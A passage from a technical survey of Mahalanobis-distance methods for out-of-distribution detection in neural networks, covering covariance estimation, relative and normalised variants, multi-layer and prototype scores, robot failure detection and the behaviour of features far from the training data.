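This makes every input look more familiar, including OOD inputs. To a first approximation, the squared distance falls by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. The step therefore helps when this sum tends to be larger for familiar inputs than for OOD ones. Lee and colleagues show that it helps in their experiments, but don't explain why the sum should be larger for familiar inputs. They took the idea from ODIN, a competing method that changes the input to raise its softmax confidence and also applies temperature scaling.

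The other addition scores the input at several depths of the network. Each block of a convolutional network outputs a stack of feature maps, and averaging each map over its area gives a short feature vector. Each layer has its own class means and tied covariance, which give a score M_ℓ. The final score is a weighted sum, α_1 M_1 + … + α_L M_L. A logistic regression trained to tell familiar examples from OOD ones sets the weights, so a layer that contributes nothing should get a weight near zero. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, early layers often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN, a set of photographed scenes, from familiar images better than the last layer did. *TrustMix* (2026) also reports a better OOD signal from intermediate layers in deep networks, but it takes a plain average over the layers, so there are no weights to fit.

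The table shows what each part contributed in 2018 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. The middle column gives the share of SVHN images that the detector flags when its threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | OOD inputs caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| With input change | 92.3% | 0.983 |
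| With several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain score catches 22 percentage points more than softmax confidence but 32 fewer than ODIN. The full method's lead over ODIN therefore comes entirely from the two additions, which both needed tuning. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from SVHN, the same OOD set they used for the test. ODIN had the same advantage, but in practice nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs they will meet later.

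They also tried tuning without any OOD images, using familiar images altered by a simple adversarial attack. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of SVHN images caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and for one trained on CIFAR-100 it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. With TinyImageNet or LSUN as the OOD set for the CIFAR-10 network, it fell by less than two points. ODIN lost more on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, dropping to 40.3%. So the method kept its lead, but the paper's claim that it maintains its performance without OOD examples holds only for some pairs of datasets.

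Tuning on the wrong OOD set can hurt detection more. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the full method on SVHN for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, then tested it on LSUN. The AUROC was 0.434, worse than guessing, compared with 0.982 after tuning on LSUN. A detector tuned on LSUN still reached 0.925 on SVHN.

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) later got weaker results when they tested the full Mahalanobis method on a wider range of OOD sets, including textures and random noise. Their paper, *IGEOOD*, proposes a competing method. For the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis method detected an average of 82.5% of OOD inputs after tuning on each OOD set, and 78.6% after tuning on adversarial images. The results varied widely between OOD sets, with standard deviations of 23 and 24 points.

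Lee and colleagues used the same score to detect adversarial images. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that makes the classifier mislabel an image, the score reached an AUROC of 0.958 with the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier detector. The attacks in this experiment were designed only to fool the classifier, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows about the detector and also tries to lower the Mahalanobis distance.

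### Directions in which familiar inputs hardly vary

If the Gaussian assumption is implausible, the score's success needs another explanation. Kamoi and Kobayashi look for it in the individual directions of feature space. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its principal components, along which the data vary independently of each other in the sense of having no correlation. Write λ_i for the variance along direction i, and y_i for how far z deviates from the class mean in that direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

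y_1²/λ_1 + y_2²/λ_2 + … + y_d²/λ_d

where d is the number of features. In the two-dimensional example, λ is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it, which is why B's small deviation counts for so much.

In the ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, nine directions account for about 70% of the variance of the 512 features on CIFAR-10. SVHN images vary more than CIFAR-10 images even in the directions where CIFAR-10 images hardly vary. To find out which directions matter, the researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance using only some of them. They also trained logistic regressions on subsets of directions to see which ones help classify the images.

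| Directions used | AUROC, nearest class mean | AUROC, one overall mean | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.9392 | 0.9392 | 94.1% |
| 1 to 9 | 0.8809 | Not reported | 94.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 0.9405 | 0.9394 | 20.5% |

The first AUROC column uses the directions that remain after subtracting class means. The other two columns use the directions of the whole training set, without subtracting class means, so they are directly comparable with each other. Directions 10 to 512 are nearly useless for choosing among the ten classes, yet they detect SVHN as well as all 512 together. Nine directions are enough for classification, perhaps because ten class means always fit in a nine-dimensional flat space. Euclidean distance, which depends mostly on the directions with large variance, had an AUROC of 0.8933.

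The middle column is the more surprising result, because a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, without class information, matches the original score to four decimals. With both additions, tuned on the same OOD set used for testing, the class-free score stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the original on all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. On these benchmarks, then, the Mahalanobis score mostly measures whether the feature vector deviates in directions where familiar inputs barely vary, and depends little on how well the input fits its nearest class. This would also explain why a poor model of the individual classes does so little harm.

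Kamoi and Kobayashi reasoned that ODIN must pick up different information because it relies on the softmax, so they added its score to the weighted sum. This did not always help on OOD sets that the detector was not tuned on. When the detector was tuned on SVHN, adding ODIN to the class-free score raised the AUROC on LSUN from 0.881 to 0.969 for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.767 to 0.564 for the one trained on CIFAR-100.

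Dividing by the variance can also hide a signal. A deviation of 3 adds 90 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 0.1, but only 1 in a direction with variance 9. If unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones mainly in directions where familiar inputs already vary a lot, the Mahalanobis score gives that difference little weight. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) treats this as a flaw of whitening, the rescaling that gives every direction a variance of 1, and examines the extent to which better covariance estimates can fix it.

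### Estimating the covariance

The score thus depends heavily on the smallest variances, which are hard to estimate from few examples. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries. With N training examples and K classes, the differences from the class means span at most N − K directions. For five examples from each of ten classes, that limit is 40, so at least 472 of the 512 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the matrix has no inverse. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) notes that the estimate is already unstable when the number of features is not much smaller than the number of examples.

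A tied covariance helps because it pools the examples of all classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about 98 for each feature of a ResNet-34, but a separate covariance for each class would use only 5,000. Pooling is not always enough. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the score to short messages to detect requests that a dialogue system was not built for. Detection was poor with five training examples per class and a covariance computed from 60 examples. A feature that is zero on every training example, as a ReLU output can be, also makes the covariance matrix impossible to invert, however many examples there are.

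*Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) simulated the problem with two familiar classes and one OOD cluster, all drawn from Gaussians with uncorrelated features of variance 1. At 1,000 features and 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was about 0.5. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its nearest training points, stayed above 0.8. For these clusters, the true Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance, which the local outlier factor used without estimating a covariance. The Mahalanobis score therefore probably failed because of errors in its estimated covariance.

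The gap was much smaller on real features. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the full Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 0.905 and the local outlier factor reached 0.924. For an EfficientNet-B3 trained on ImageNet, the two methods scored almost the same on all three OOD sets.

There are three common remedies for a covariance matrix that has no usable inverse. One is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions with non-zero variance and ignores the rest. It always exists, but an input that differs from the training data only in the ignored directions gets a distance of zero. This is a serious risk because Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal in directions with little variance.

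Shrinkage instead mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

where v is the average variance over all directions and α lies between 0 and 1. No direction then has zero variance. The Ledoit–Wolf formula computes from the data the α that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix, so there is nothing to tune. In the two-dimensional example, α = 0.1 changes the variances from 1.9 and 0.1 to 1.81 and 0.19. B's squared distance drops from 20 to 10.5, while A's rises slightly, from 4.2 to 4.4. The order survives, but the contrast is weaker, and stronger shrinkage would weaken it further. Shrinkage may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applied it to the features of pretrained networks and found that it had limited impact on overall performance.

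The simplest remedy keeps only the variance of each feature and sets every correlation to zero. Gomes and colleagues chose this for their method because the covariance matrices they computed were often nearly impossible to invert and had most of their weight on the diagonal. This discards useful information when the correlations matter. In the two-dimensional example, both features have a variance of 1, so the diagonal version is the Euclidean distance and would again rank A as more unusual than B.

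### Cost and new classes

The matrix needs inverting only once per trained network, and *TrustMix* describes the computation as negligible next to training. At test time, the plain score adds little computation to an ordinary forward pass. A program can store a matrix B with BᵀB = Σ⁻¹, multiply z by it once, and then take ordinary squared distances to the stored vectors Bc_k. For 512 features and ten classes, this takes about 267,000 multiplications. DUQ needs about ten times as many because it uses one matrix per class.

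Changing the input takes far more computation because it needs a gradient, and Lee and colleagues compute a separate altered image for each layer. A ResNet-34 scored at five depths needs one ordinary forward pass, then five backward passes and five more forward passes, although those for early layers can stop early.

As in prototypical networks, a new class needs only the average of its feature vectors as a centroid. Lee and colleagues also compute its covariance Σ_new and update the shared matrix of the K existing classes:

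Σ ← (K Σ + Σ_new) / (K + 1)

They tested this on a ResNet-34 that had learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100, adding the other 50 one at a time. They measured the area under a curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones, produced by varying a bias between the two groups. The Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for nearest class mean in Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained with a small store of old examples. When they started with all 100 classes and added 100 from ImageNet, the scores were 22.1%, 17.1% and 15.6%, respectively. Using the covariance therefore improved on plain class means, but accuracy stayed low for all three methods as classes were added.

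The update gives every class equal weight, regardless of how many examples it has. A class with a single example has a covariance of zero, so adding 50 such classes to the original 50 would halve Σ and double every squared distance, including those of familiar inputs. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) avoids this by keeping the original covariance and computing only the means of new classes.

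### Detecting failures in robots

The class-free form of the score also suits networks without classes, such as vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's next movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies the score to these models, aiming to detect that the robot is about to fail at its task early enough for a person to step in.

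These models predict a short sequence of actions at a time, and a linear layer computes each action from its own feature vector. Seligmann and colleagues fit a separate mean and covariance to each position in the sequence, using the model's fine-tuning data. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix to each covariance to make it invertible, and use the largest squared distance over all positions as the suspicion score. The models normally generate actions from random noise, which would add random variation to the features, so the detector always starts from the same noise sample.

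They tested two models, the 0.9-billion-parameter X-VLA and the 3.6-billion-parameter π0.5, on six real tasks with roughly 80 attempts each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of attempts that fail for a random one. The Mahalanobis score alone achieved areas from 0.78 to 1.00 for X-VLA and from 0.58 to 0.95 for π0.5. In one case, a kitchen task with π0.5, its result also depended on the noise sample, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

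The complete detector also checks whether successive plans agree, and raises an alarm if either this check or the Mahalanobis score crosses its threshold. In a large simulated benchmark, the consistency check alone had a higher average area than the Mahalanobis score (0.96 against 0.87 for X-VLA, and 0.75 against 0.64 for π0.5). Combining the two did not improve on those areas, but it gave earlier warnings for X-VLA at comparable precision. The Mahalanobis score was most useful when a robot repeated the same failed movement smoothly, without the jerks that the consistency check detects.

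The whole detector increased the time per prediction from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5. Preparing it for one task required about an hour to extract the features and three minutes to compute the means and covariances. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the detector can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because both the features and the planned movements may then look normal.

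## Changes to the Mahalanobis score and what each gives up

Lee and colleagues' score works well on some networks and badly on others. Later methods keep its class means but subtract a second distance, rescale the feature vectors, or use more layers or more centroids. All of them improve average results on standard benchmarks. But unlike the plain score, most of the modified scores do not keep growing as z moves away from every class.

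### Subtracting a background distance

The plain Mahalanobis score is weakest on near-OOD inputs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the directions of feature space that do not help to tell the classes apart. Near-OOD and familiar inputs deviate by about the same amount in these directions, which adds a large amount to both scores and hides the difference in the other directions.

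Their remedy fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels. With c_0 and Σ_0 as the mean and covariance of this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis distance of class k is

R_k = (z − c_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c_k) − (z − c_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − c_0)

and the smallest R_k is the suspicion score. Apart from a constant, R_k is −2 times the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the density of z under the Gaussian of class k divided by its density under the background Gaussian. A low score therefore means that z fits a particular class much better than it fits the training data in general.

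In a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images deviated clearly more than CIFAR-100 images only along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The subtraction reduced the contribution of the remaining directions to nearly zero. The table gives AUROCs for this pair and other near-OOD pairs, including DNA sequences and requests to a dialogue system.

| Network | Familiar and OOD data | Plain | Relative |
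|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Convolutional network | DNA sequences | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, pretrained only | Dialogue requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Dialogue requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |

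The gains are largest for pretrained networks that have not been fine-tuned on the familiar classes. After fine-tuning, the plain score is slightly better in two of these cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not separate the classes, leaving little to subtract. On the DNA data, however, the relative score still raised the AUROC of a fine-tuned BERT from 0.559 to 0.720. Softmax confidence came closer to the relative score, within 2.5 points, reaching 0.801 on the first pair and 0.665 on the DNA sequences.

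The relative score was also more stable during training. On the DNA data, the plain score's AUROC peaked at 0.662 after 50,000 steps and fell to 0.531 by step 500,000, although the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score's AUROC rose with the accuracy and then levelled off.

### Where the relative score stays constant

Ren and colleagues do not discuss what the subtraction costs on inputs far from the data, but the cost follows from the two covariance matrices. The derivation here is not theirs. The covariance of all the training features is the sum of two parts,

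Σ_0 = Σ + B

where Σ is the tied covariance within the classes and B is the covariance of the class means around c_0, weighted by class frequency. The K class means lie in a flat space of at most K − 1 dimensions, so B has at most K − 1 directions with any variance.

Suppose that Σ and B have the same principal directions, and that one of these has variance w within the classes and b between them. For a large deviation y in this direction, the plain score grows as y²/w and the background distance as y²/(w + b). Their difference grows as

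y² × b / (w (w + b))

which is zero if b = 0. The relative score therefore grows in at most K − 1 directions. If the principal directions differ, the limit is the same. Moving z along a vector v leaves every R_k unchanged if (c_k − c_0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v = 0 for every class, which amounts to at most K − 1 independent conditions on v.

For example, take two equally common classes with means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. The background Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 5 along the horizontal axis, and a variance of 1 along the vertical axis. The point (2, t) has a squared distance of t² from the nearer class mean and 4/5 + t² from the background mean, so its relative score is −0.8 for every t. This means (2, 1000) gets the same score as the class mean at (2, 0). The point (0, 0), halfway between the classes, scores 4 and is therefore rated more anomalous than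 both.

With ten classes and 512 features, the relative score is constant in at least 503 directions. It loses the quadratic term in all but K − 1 directions, while class probabilities from tied-covariance GDA lose it in every direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that directions 10 to 512 of a CIFAR-10 network were enough to detect SVHN, and the subtraction in the relative score removes most of what such directions contribute.

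Ren and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated data in which the OOD cluster differs from the classes only in the one feature that separates the classes from each other. The plain score had an AUROC of 0.831, and the relative score detected every OOD point. If the OOD cluster differed only in the other features, the relative score would do no better than guessing, however far away the cluster was.

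### Removing the length of the feature vector

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) starts from a different problem, which is that the shared Gaussian fits the lengths of the feature vectors poorly. In high dimensions, a Gaussian produces vectors of nearly equal length. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, about 95% of the vectors would have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4. Müller and Hein tested this on a SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 features, and found that the actual lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them.

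This variation makes short feature vectors look familiar. Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0) and a vertical spread of 1. If its horizontal spread is also 1, a vector near (0, 0) has a squared distance of about 100. If varying lengths raise the horizontal spread to 5, the squared distance falls to about 4, and about one in seven members of a Gaussian class would score higher. In the SwinV2-B, short vectors got low suspicion scores whether or not they came from familiar images. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the Mahalanobis score can miss inputs that a person would reject at a glance.

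Their remedy divides every feature vector by its length,

z → z / ‖z‖

before computing the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each test input. The network needs no retraining. The covariances of the individual classes then resemble the shared one more closely. A measure of their disagreement, which is 0 for identical covariances, fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2-B.

The fit is still imperfect with normalisation. When the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the 2,500 rejected images come from 634 of the 1,000 classes without normalisation and 728 with it. If rejection did not depend on the class, they would come from about 923 classes.

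Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD sets from OpenOOD. They measured the miss rate (FPR95), the share of OOD images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Normalisation lowered the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved 41 of the 44 models. One ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss, went from 95.5% to 44.5% and accounts for 1.2 points of the average drop. On CIFAR-100, the average over eight models fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

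The clearest improvement came on 17 kinds of synthetic image, where a miss rate of 10% or more counted as a failure. The plain score failed on 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP. The normalised score failed on none of them.

Two of the three models that got worse were vision transformers trained with "augreg", a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation. The lengths of their feature vectors already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts, so normalisation had little to correct. The larger model's miss rate rose from 21.0% to 23.9%, which suggests that the lengths carried some useful information.

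Normalisation discards all information about the feature vector's length, as the enhanced isotropy maximisation loss does. The score no longer grows as z moves away from the origin along a ray, and it is bounded because all normalised vectors lie on a sphere. How much this matters depends on the network. OOD images often have short feature vectors, but Müller and Hein show that in ordinary pretrained models these can also be longer than those of familiar images. They found that the plain score detected OOD images better after they artificially lengthened the feature vectors and worse after they shortened them.

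### Removing only part of the length

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, turn normalisation into a matter of degree. They replace z with

z / ‖z‖^β

and then fit the Mahalanobis score as before. The new vector has length ‖z‖^(1−β). At β = 0 nothing changes, and β = 1 is the full normalisation of Müller and Hein. Two vectors of length 10 and 40 become 3.2 and 6.3 long at β = 0.5, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2. At β = 1.5 their lengths are 0.32 and 0.16, and the longer vector has become the shorter one.

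The exponent β also determines how the score behaves far from the data. The squared distance grows roughly as ‖z‖^(2−2β), so it increases without limit for any β below 1, more slowly than the plain score if β is between 0 and 1 and faster if β is negative. If β is above 1, the normalization moves very long vectors close to the origin, so they get nearly the same score whatever their direction.

The best exponent varied widely between models and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues therefore choose it for each model using familiar data alone:

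1. For each β on a grid between −2 and 2, rescale the feature vectors of held-out ImageNet training images.
2. Estimate the local intrinsic dimension m, the number of directions in which the data extend around a typical point.
3. Sort the variances of the within-class covariance from largest to smallest, plot their logarithms against their rank, and fit a line with slope s.
4. Compute P = m × |s|, and choose the β inside the grid at which P differs most from the average of its values at the two ends.

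The estimate of m uses the distances from a point to its 50 nearest neighbours. On a line, the 25th neighbour is about half as far away as the 50th, while in ten dimensions it is about 93% as far. The slope s measures how quickly the variances fall, so a steep slope means a few directions hold most of the within-class variation.

Models with a lower P at β = 0 tended to have lower miss rates. But within one model, P usually rises and then falls as β increases, and step 4 picks the β at the peak. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across models need not determine the best β within one. They argue that both quantities affect how much the score varies among familiar inputs. A formula that combines them with the curvature of the variance plot had a median rank correlation of 0.54 with this variation, but the correlation differed widely between models. The selection rule's results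 therefore support it more than this explanation does.

Measurements on familiar data can also help in choosing between scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* uses eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network's features to gather tightly and symmetrically around their class means, to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors. The predictor was trained on one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, and then applied to another, ResNet-18. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. But this comparison counts only the best detector on the shortlist, and someone without OOD data would still have to guess which one that is.

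### The variants on the same test sets

Müller and Hein used the same five OOD sets as Janiak and colleagues, so the table puts their average miss rates side by side. The rates are in percent, for Müller and Hein's 44 models and the 21 transformers of Janiak and colleagues. One of the sets, NINCO, also has its own columns because its creators checked that it contains no objects from the ImageNet classes. ViM, a strong competing method, combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

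| Score | 44 models, all sets | 21 models, all sets | 44 models, NINCO | 21 models, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 40.4 | 53.8 | 46.5 |
| Relative | 41.8 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| Normalised | 34.9 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| Relative and normalised | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 42.1 |
| Chosen β | Not tested | 37.2 | Not tested | 44.5 |
| Relative with chosen β | Not tested | 37.3 | Not tested | 41.8 |
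| ViM | 41.9 | 37.7 | 54.9 | 51.5 |

Normalisation gains 7.6 points in one study and 2.8 in the other, so the benefit depends heavily on the choice of models. The two studies also report different results for what seems to be the same model, a base-size vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe. Its plain Mahalanobis score has a miss rate of 25.7% in one study and 35.7% in the other, and its ImageNet accuracy is 84.5% and 78.5% respectively. This suggests that the researchers prepared the images differently, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns.

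Choosing β improves on full normalisation by only 0.4 points on average. Across the 21 models, the chosen β beat both the plain and the normalised score on 10, matched the better of the two on four, and fell short of the better one on seven. Three models, with gains of 2.9, 2.9 and 4.0 points, account for the whole average improvement. Two of them are augreg transformers on which full normalisation does harm and the chosen β gives almost the same result as unnormalised features, so much of the method's value comes from avoiding normalisation where it does harm.

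The relative score helps more on NINCO than on average, as expected of a score designed for near-OOD inputs. It helps most on models that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For one version of EVA02, a large pretrained transformer, the miss rate over all five sets fell from 56.5% to 36.7%. But for DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, it rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

Müller and Hein's results for a standard ResNet-50 seem to show the drawback derived above. The relative score lowered the network's miss rate on NINCO from 69.9% to 58.2% but raised the average over all five sets from 49.5% to 62.5%, so the average over the other four must have risen from about 44% to 64%. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with 1,000 classes the relative score is constant in at least 1,049 directions. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 show the same pattern. Constant directions alone do not determine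 the result, because the relative score improved both averages for EfficientNetV2-S, which has 1,280 features and at least 281 such directions. A network with fewer than 1,000 features may have no exactly constant directions on ImageNet, but the score still grows slowly in directions where the class means barely differ.

Janiak and colleagues also measured the miss rate using only some of the principal directions. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, while a vision transformer without fine-tuning did best with mainly low-variance ones. This helps reconcile Ren and colleagues' view that the low-variance directions are noise with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that they contain the signal.

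### Several layers

Lee and colleagues had combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers in 2018, using weights fitted to examples of OOD inputs. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, drop both the fitted weights and the covariance. They take the outputs of the last three stages of a convolutional network, average each feature map over its area, and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. For every stage ℓ and class k, the average of these vectors, again rescaled to length 1, gives a prototype p_ℓk. The suspicion score is

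1 − (1/3) × the sum over the three stages of the largest value, over all classes k, of z_ℓ · p_ℓk

where z_ℓ is the rescaled vector of the input at stage ℓ. Each dot product is the cosine of the angle between the input and a prototype. Equal weights worked better than favouring the early, middle or late stage, and 5% to 10% of the training images were enough to compute good prototypes.

Using three stages gave better average results than the last stage alone on all three training sets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over five OOD sets was 0.950, compared with 0.866 for a Mahalanobis score and 0.908 for softmax confidence. A separate test shows that the gain depends on the type of OOD input. The table gives AUROCs with the other CIFAR dataset as the near OOD set and SVHN as the more distant one.

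| Network and training set | Other CIFAR, softmax | Other CIFAR, three stages | SVHN, softmax | SVHN, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.955 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.868 | 0.883 | 0.935 | 0.987 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.676 | 0.798 | 0.963 |

The method is much better than softmax confidence on SVHN in all four cases, but worse on the other CIFAR dataset in three of them. This is probably because earlier stages respond more to colour and texture, which distinguish house numbers from photographs of objects but not one set of object photographs from another.

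On ImageNet, the average AUROC for a ResNet-50 rose from 0.836 with the Mahalanobis score to 0.870. Most of the gain came from close-ups of textures, where AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.961, while two sets of photographed scenes gained about one point or less. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing the logits, did better on RegNet, another convolutional network (0.929 against 0.894), but very badly on the ResNet-50. Gul and colleagues did not include the normalised Mahalanobis score in their comparison, and only two of their four ImageNet OOD sets also appear in the OpenOOD comparison.

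The method uses cosines, so the length of the vector has no effect at any stage. It also uses no covariance, so a deviation in a direction where familiar inputs hardly vary counts the same as one in any other direction.

### Several centroids per class

A single mean describes a class badly if its members form separate groups. Suppose half of a class lies around (−3, 0) and half around (3, 0), with a variance of 1 in each group. The class mean is (0, 0), where there are hardly any examples, and the variance along the horizontal axis is 10. The mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most familiar score possible. With one centroid per group and a variance of 1, the same point's squared distance to either centroid would be 9.

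PALM, a 2024 method, trains a network with six prototypes for every class. Peng, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that classes differ too much to all have the same number of prototypes. When they trained PALM on CIFAR-100, 55 of its 600 prototypes almost coincided with a prototype of another class, as with leopards and tigers.

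Their own method, APEX, chooses the number for each class before training. It extracts features of the training images with DINOv2, fits mixtures of Gaussians with different numbers of components to each class, and keeps the number that minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

(number of parameters) × ln n − 2 ln L

where n is the number of images in the class and L is the likelihood of the fitted mixture. With 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, each extra parameter has to raise 2 ln L by at least 6.2 to be worthwhile. Training then pulls each image towards the prototypes of its class, which lie on a sphere.

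The final score does not measure the distance to these prototypes. It uses the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance to one mean per class, divided by

1 + α × Conf(k)

where Conf(k) is higher if the prototypes of class k are close to their own examples and far from other classes. It also rises with the number of prototypes, so a class with many of them accepts inputs from farther away. The additional prototypes therefore affect detection mainly through the features that the network learns.

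For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the average miss rate on five OOD sets was 33.4% with PALM, 30.1% with adaptive numbers of prototypes per class, and 29.3% when the adjusted score was added. The adjusted score's gain of 0.8 points is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, about 1.4 points. When Peng and colleagues shuffled the adaptive numbers among the classes, the miss rate was 30.8%. Matching the number of prototypes to the class therefore accounts for only 0.7 of the 3.3 points gained by varying it, although they treat this experiment as proof that the matching is essential.

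On near-OOD sets, the full method lowered the average miss rate from 66.5% to 63.3%, so it still accepted most OOD images. With 100 of the ImageNet classes as training data, the gain was 1.5 points. Unlike the other changes to the Mahalanobis score, APEX cannot be added to an existing classifier. Training takes 500 passes through the data, and choosing the number of prototypes requires a second, much more broadly trained network.

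## What the feature extractor must preserve

A distance-based head computes its scores from the feature vector z alone, so it cannot detect an input unlike the training data if the feature extractor has mapped that input onto a class centroid. Whether a classifier's confidence falls far from its training data therefore depends on how z changes as the input x changes.

### Features along a ray

Hein and colleagues' argument about rays, which they applied to logits, also describes feature vectors. The extension to distance-based heads below is not theirs, but it needs only one more step. As the factor α grows, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on a ReLU feature extractor computes

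z = αVx + a

Here V has one row per feature instead of one per class, and a is a vector of offsets. By the triangle inequality, the distance from z to a centroid c is at least

α‖Vx‖ − ‖a − c‖

This distance grows without limit as α increases, unless Vx is zero. For example, suppose ‖Vx‖ is 0.5, ‖a − c‖ is 3 and σ is 1. At α = 10, the distance is at least 2 and the kernel value is at most about 0.14. At α = 20, the distance is at least 7 and the kernel value is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Batch normalisation doesn't change the argument, because at test time it only multiplies each feature by one constant and adds another.

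On the same extractor, a linear head's logit for class k is α(w_k · Vx) plus a constant. If Vx were zero, every logit would stay constant as α grows, and the confidence could not tend to 1. So on any ray where a linear head's confidence tends to 1, Vx is nonzero and the distance to every centroid grows. Replacing the linear head of a trained ReLU network with an unnormalised kernel value therefore removes the overconfidence that the theorem predicts, without retraining.

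Some scores need more than a non-zero Vx. The squared Mahalanobis distance grows as α²(Vx)ᵀΣ⁻¹(Vx), so a non-zero Vx is enough if Σ is invertible. With a pseudo-inverse, or with the relative Mahalanobis distance, the score stops growing if Vx lies in directions that don't affect it. DUQ's certainty cannot fall to zero if the matrix W_c of even one class maps Vx to zero.

Like the original theorem, this result covers only inputs that have been scaled up far enough. Before an input reaches that scale, z can pass close to a centroid, and all valid images are within the range where this can happen.

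### Features of limited length

Unbounded distances also require a feature extractor whose outputs can grow without limit. Many transformers end with a layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With D features, the result is never longer than √D, or 27.7 for 768 features. The learned multipliers and offsets that usually follow can change this limit but not remove it. Rescaling features to length 1 also limits their size. In both cases, z stays within a fixed distance of every centroid. This again follows directly from the formulas and is not a published result.

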